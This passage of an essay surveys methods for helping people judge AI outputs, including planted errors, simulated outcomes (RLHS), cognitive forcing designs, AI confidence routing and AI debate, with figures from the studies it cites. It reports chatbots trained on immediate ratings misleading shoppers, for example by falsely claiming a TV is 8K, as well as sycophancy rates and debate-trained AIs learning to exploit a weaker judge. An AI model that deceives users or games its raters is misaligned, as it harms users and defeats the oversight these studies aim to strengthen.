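Mistakes that were missed at first and found later are a good source of realistic errors. Anthropic used such bugs to test its automated code reviewer. This source still leaves out mistakes that nobody has found.

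The number of planted errors also matters. People seem to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, so a reviewer who meets one error in every ten outputs may be more alert than she is in a normal week. Planting errors all year round would give her a reason to stay alert, but she would spend time on fake problems, and the company would have to remove every error she missed. A hospital shouldn't plant a wrong dose in a live prescription unless it is certain that nobody could act on it.

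### Asking later

Planted errors only work where there is a right answer. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the best evidence is often what happens afterwards. Developers could ask for a rating after the outcome, but this is slow and lets people act on bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried simulating the outcome in *RLHS*.

In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice right away, so they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make them too optimistic. For example, a chatbot can get a good rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has the 8K screen she wants. In Liang's method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model then provides what the customer would have found out later, such as whether the television is really 8K. The evaluator chooses the better conversation only after this information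 is revealed, so exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot get a good rating.

Language models simulated the customers and evaluators during training, but Liang and colleagues tested the results on 200 people. Each person shopped with one of two chatbots, rated it, learned whether the purchase met their requirements, and then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
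|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The value to the customer was −1 if the purchase failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Customers of the first chatbot were therefore worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, yet they rated it as highly as the other one until they learned the outcome. A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

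This was an easy case for the method, because the store's data included whether each television was 8K. Nobody has such data on how a sister will react to a stern message. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives a chatbot no incentive to mislead people, as long as what the chatbot tells them can't influence the simulation. But the chatbot would still learn from any consistent mistake in the simulation. If the simulated sister always forgave people, the chatbot would learn that stern messages do no harm.

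The models were also small and are now old. The training had little effect on sycophancy. In a general test, the models gave sycophantic answers 68.5% of the time before training, 70% after training on immediate ratings, and 66.7% after training with simulated outcomes.

### Asking about outcomes

A company can also ask users what happened instead of how helpful the AI was. It might ask whether the user sent the message, whether her sister replied, or whether anyone had to repair the code. People can usually answer these questions correctly, even if they don't know what would have happened without the AI.

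An A/B test can show which version of an AI helps more without users having to judge how much it helped them. Randomly assigning people to the versions provides a comparison they can't make themselves. If 30% of people with version A had to redo the work within a week, compared with 20% of people with version B, then B saved one person in ten from redoing it. The company has to wait the extra week for results and make sure that about the same share of people answer in both groups. If the people whom version A served worst have stopped using it and don't reply, A will look better than it is.

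The same idea could improve staff surveys. METR is optimistic that carefully chosen questions, combined with time-use studies, could give useful information about productivity. In Yu's chatbot experiments, people made mistakes mainly because they underestimated how long they would spend with the chatbot. Asking employees how many minutes they spent yesterday on prompting, waiting and checking might therefore give a better answer than asking how much faster AI makes them. Nobody seems to have tested this on the long, varied tasks that AI agents now do.

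### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to improve people's judgement by making them think before they see what the AI recommends. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI.

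| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so lower accuracy on the other meals must have offset most of the improvement. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%, though the difference could be noise.

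If that loss is real, the designs are worth using only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, or when its mistakes are unusually serious. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. A hospital might accept that drop to prevent a few fatal mistakes, but a company sorting customer emails probably shouldn't.

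When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, they rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But it was significant among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also gained the most from the forcing designs when the AI was wrong. If a company had asked these people which design to keep, they would have tended to choose one that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

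### Unlocking AI after people engage

The three forcing designs make people think when they are about to judge the AI's answer. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to make them think earlier. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot that offered guidance at first and wrote text only once the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it. Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages on the same subject, four of which were flawed.

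People who had to earn the chatbot's help took 17.4 minutes on average to judge the passages, compared with 22.2 minutes for those with the ordinary chatbot. They did not find significantly more flaws. When they found one, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the other group. But across all the flawed passages, including those they missed, they identified the type correctly 44% of the time, compared with 38%, and this difference was not significant.

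They had also spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so the total time was the same. They reported putting in more effort but were about as satisfied with their essays. This is encouraging because it suggests people don't necessarily mind a design that makes them do more of the work.

However, the tutoring mode, rather than the unlocking rule, might have made people quicker. The ordinary chatbot didn't have this mode, and people in the other group used it for 81% of their prompts. Su and colleagues also tested a group whose tutoring chatbot unlocked after a matched delay, regardless of what they had written. This group took 20.3 minutes to judge the passages, which suggests that the rule helped. But the researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the full chatbot. In any case, the experiment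 gives no good evidence that the design helps people catch more errors.

### Showing confidence, or using it

If people can't tell which answers to doubt, the AI could display its confidence in each one. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Qazi's traffic light improved doctors' diagnostic scores, but Buçinca and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

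The AI's confidence seems more useful for deciding whether a person or the AI should make the judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

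This also means people have to read only 15% of the sentences, but nobody reads the rest. On these figures, about 125 of the AI's mistakes were in the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. A company using this method would also need to check a random sample of those sentences, especially after every update, because an update might make the AI's confidence less reliable.

### Telling people how accurate they were

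With planted errors, reviewers could also get feedback on their own accuracy. If a reviewer was 90% sure of each of 50 judgements and only 35 were right, she would learn to be less confident in general. To learn which judgements to doubt, she would have to see the 15 mistakes and find something they have in common.

The notes in Maier's fraction experiment improved neither kind of calibration, but they described how people had used the chatbot rather than how accurate their predictions had been, so this result is weak evidence against feedback on accuracy. A proper test would give half of a company's reviewers their results on planted errors each week and check whether they caught more of the new planted errors than the other half did.

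### Giving the judge an AI helper

AI can also help people judge AI. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only one significantly improved people's overall accuracy. It showed them the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict.

People who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong. The best form of help was therefore to give people evidence they could check without telling them what to conclude.

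Combining the evidence with the division of labour raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence took part later and many had done the task before. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. A company therefore can't assume from one test that a helper will stay useful.

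*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people an AI's two best answers helped when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and treats this as a sign of over-reliance. But showing people evidence alone produced the same pattern in Jain's experiment, where it was the best result anyone achieved. It matters more whether people do worse than they would have done alone. In the same study, the pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers directly.

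### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope each AI will expose the other's mistakes. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

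The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right, whereas debate gave people a reason to doubt each side. When the single adviser correctly opposed someone's first answer, that person ended up agreeing with it 75% of the time, compared with 51% when it opposed a correct answer.

Debate also improved calibration, though not to a high standard. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between people's confidence and the truth, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who was 50% sure of everything would score 0.25, slightly worse than people who used debate but considerably better than people with a single adviser.

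*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which is partly why accuracy began below 50%. If the debate had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen to about 50% anyway. Only the 7.6 points above 50% suggest that people could tell which side was right, and with roughly 90 judges, that could be luck. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. In it, people got 63% right after reading a debate and before discussing it with others.

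Discussion added nothing, but combining separate votes and giving more weight to confident judges worked better. Groups that did this were right 65.3% of the time. People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right, as three quarters of those who were at least 85% sure were correct.

Having a cheaper AI judge the debates, which companies might prefer, was unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

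### Does a helper only move the problem?

A person who relies on an AI critic has to judge whether the critic is right, which seems to bring back the original problem. Scientific peer review provides some evidence, because AI now reviews papers on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people at a major AI conference, who preferred AI-written reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. These are impressions, though, and people could favour a review because it looks thorough, just as they favour long chatbot answers.

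*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which 45 scientists examined human and AI criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human review 48.2%. Yet GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct than the human ones. An editor who acted on every criticism from GPT-5.2 would sometimes make authors fix things that weren't wrong.

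AI reviews also overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did, so a second AI critic may add little. Two critics that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but the full 20% if they always miss the same errors. In the second case, their agreement will make the reviewer more confident for no good reason.

Even so, a helper can make the problem easier. It is much easier to check a claim that the total on page 12 is wrong than to find the mistake in a 40-page paper. Quotations are also easy to check, since anyone can look them up. But if the helper offers only a verdict, or an argument that the judge can't check, the judge has to decide whether to trust the helper, which is no easier than the original problem. The company can also test the helper with planted errors, as it would test a human reviewer.

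Training AIs to debate can also teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AIs trained to win debates in front of a weaker AI judge learned to do this, though they also became more accurate at mathematics. In another experiment they cite, debate training led to less exploitation than standard training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the problem, but developers would still need to check some verdicts against known answers.

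### Which check for which decision

Training depends most on whether annotators choose the better answer in each pair. A developer can test this by mixing in pairs where it already knows which answer is better, such as a plain correct reply and a longer, more flattering one with a mistake in it. If annotators choose the wrong answer in 40% of these pairs but only 10% of pairs where both replies are equally plain, length or flattery is misleading them, and adding more annotators won't help. The developer could give annotators quotations to check, or use simulated outcomes for purchases and similar decisions where it knows the facts.

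Companies already assign users to versions at random when deciding what to release, which is the hard part of running an experiment. They mostly need to measure something better than approval, such as how often people had to redo the work, and wait long enough for that rework to happen. Doing this would have delayed OpenAI's April 2025 update, but the company withdrew that update within days anyway.

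Companies compare staff survey answers with a fixed threshold, so they need to correct the answers for average error. Suppose a company's researchers say that AI makes them four times as productive, and the company then tests 20 of them in a timed, blind-graded experiment. If those 20 had also claimed a fourfold gain but the experiment measures a twofold gain, the company could reasonably halve everyone's estimate. This works only if the other researchers exaggerate about as much and the experiment covers the same kinds of work. A company whose corrected figure is close to the threshold should take precautions as if it had crossed it, because an experiment with 20 people can't reliably detect a small difference.

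Daily review can't take long. A reviewer with 200 outputs a week can't form her own opinion of each one before looking at the AI's, but she can do it for the 20 where a mistake would do the most harm. For the rest, she could use quotations or specific criticisms that she can check quickly. She should also read a small random sample in full, including outputs for which the AI's confidence is high, because an update could make the AI worse at a task that nobody thought to test with planted errors.
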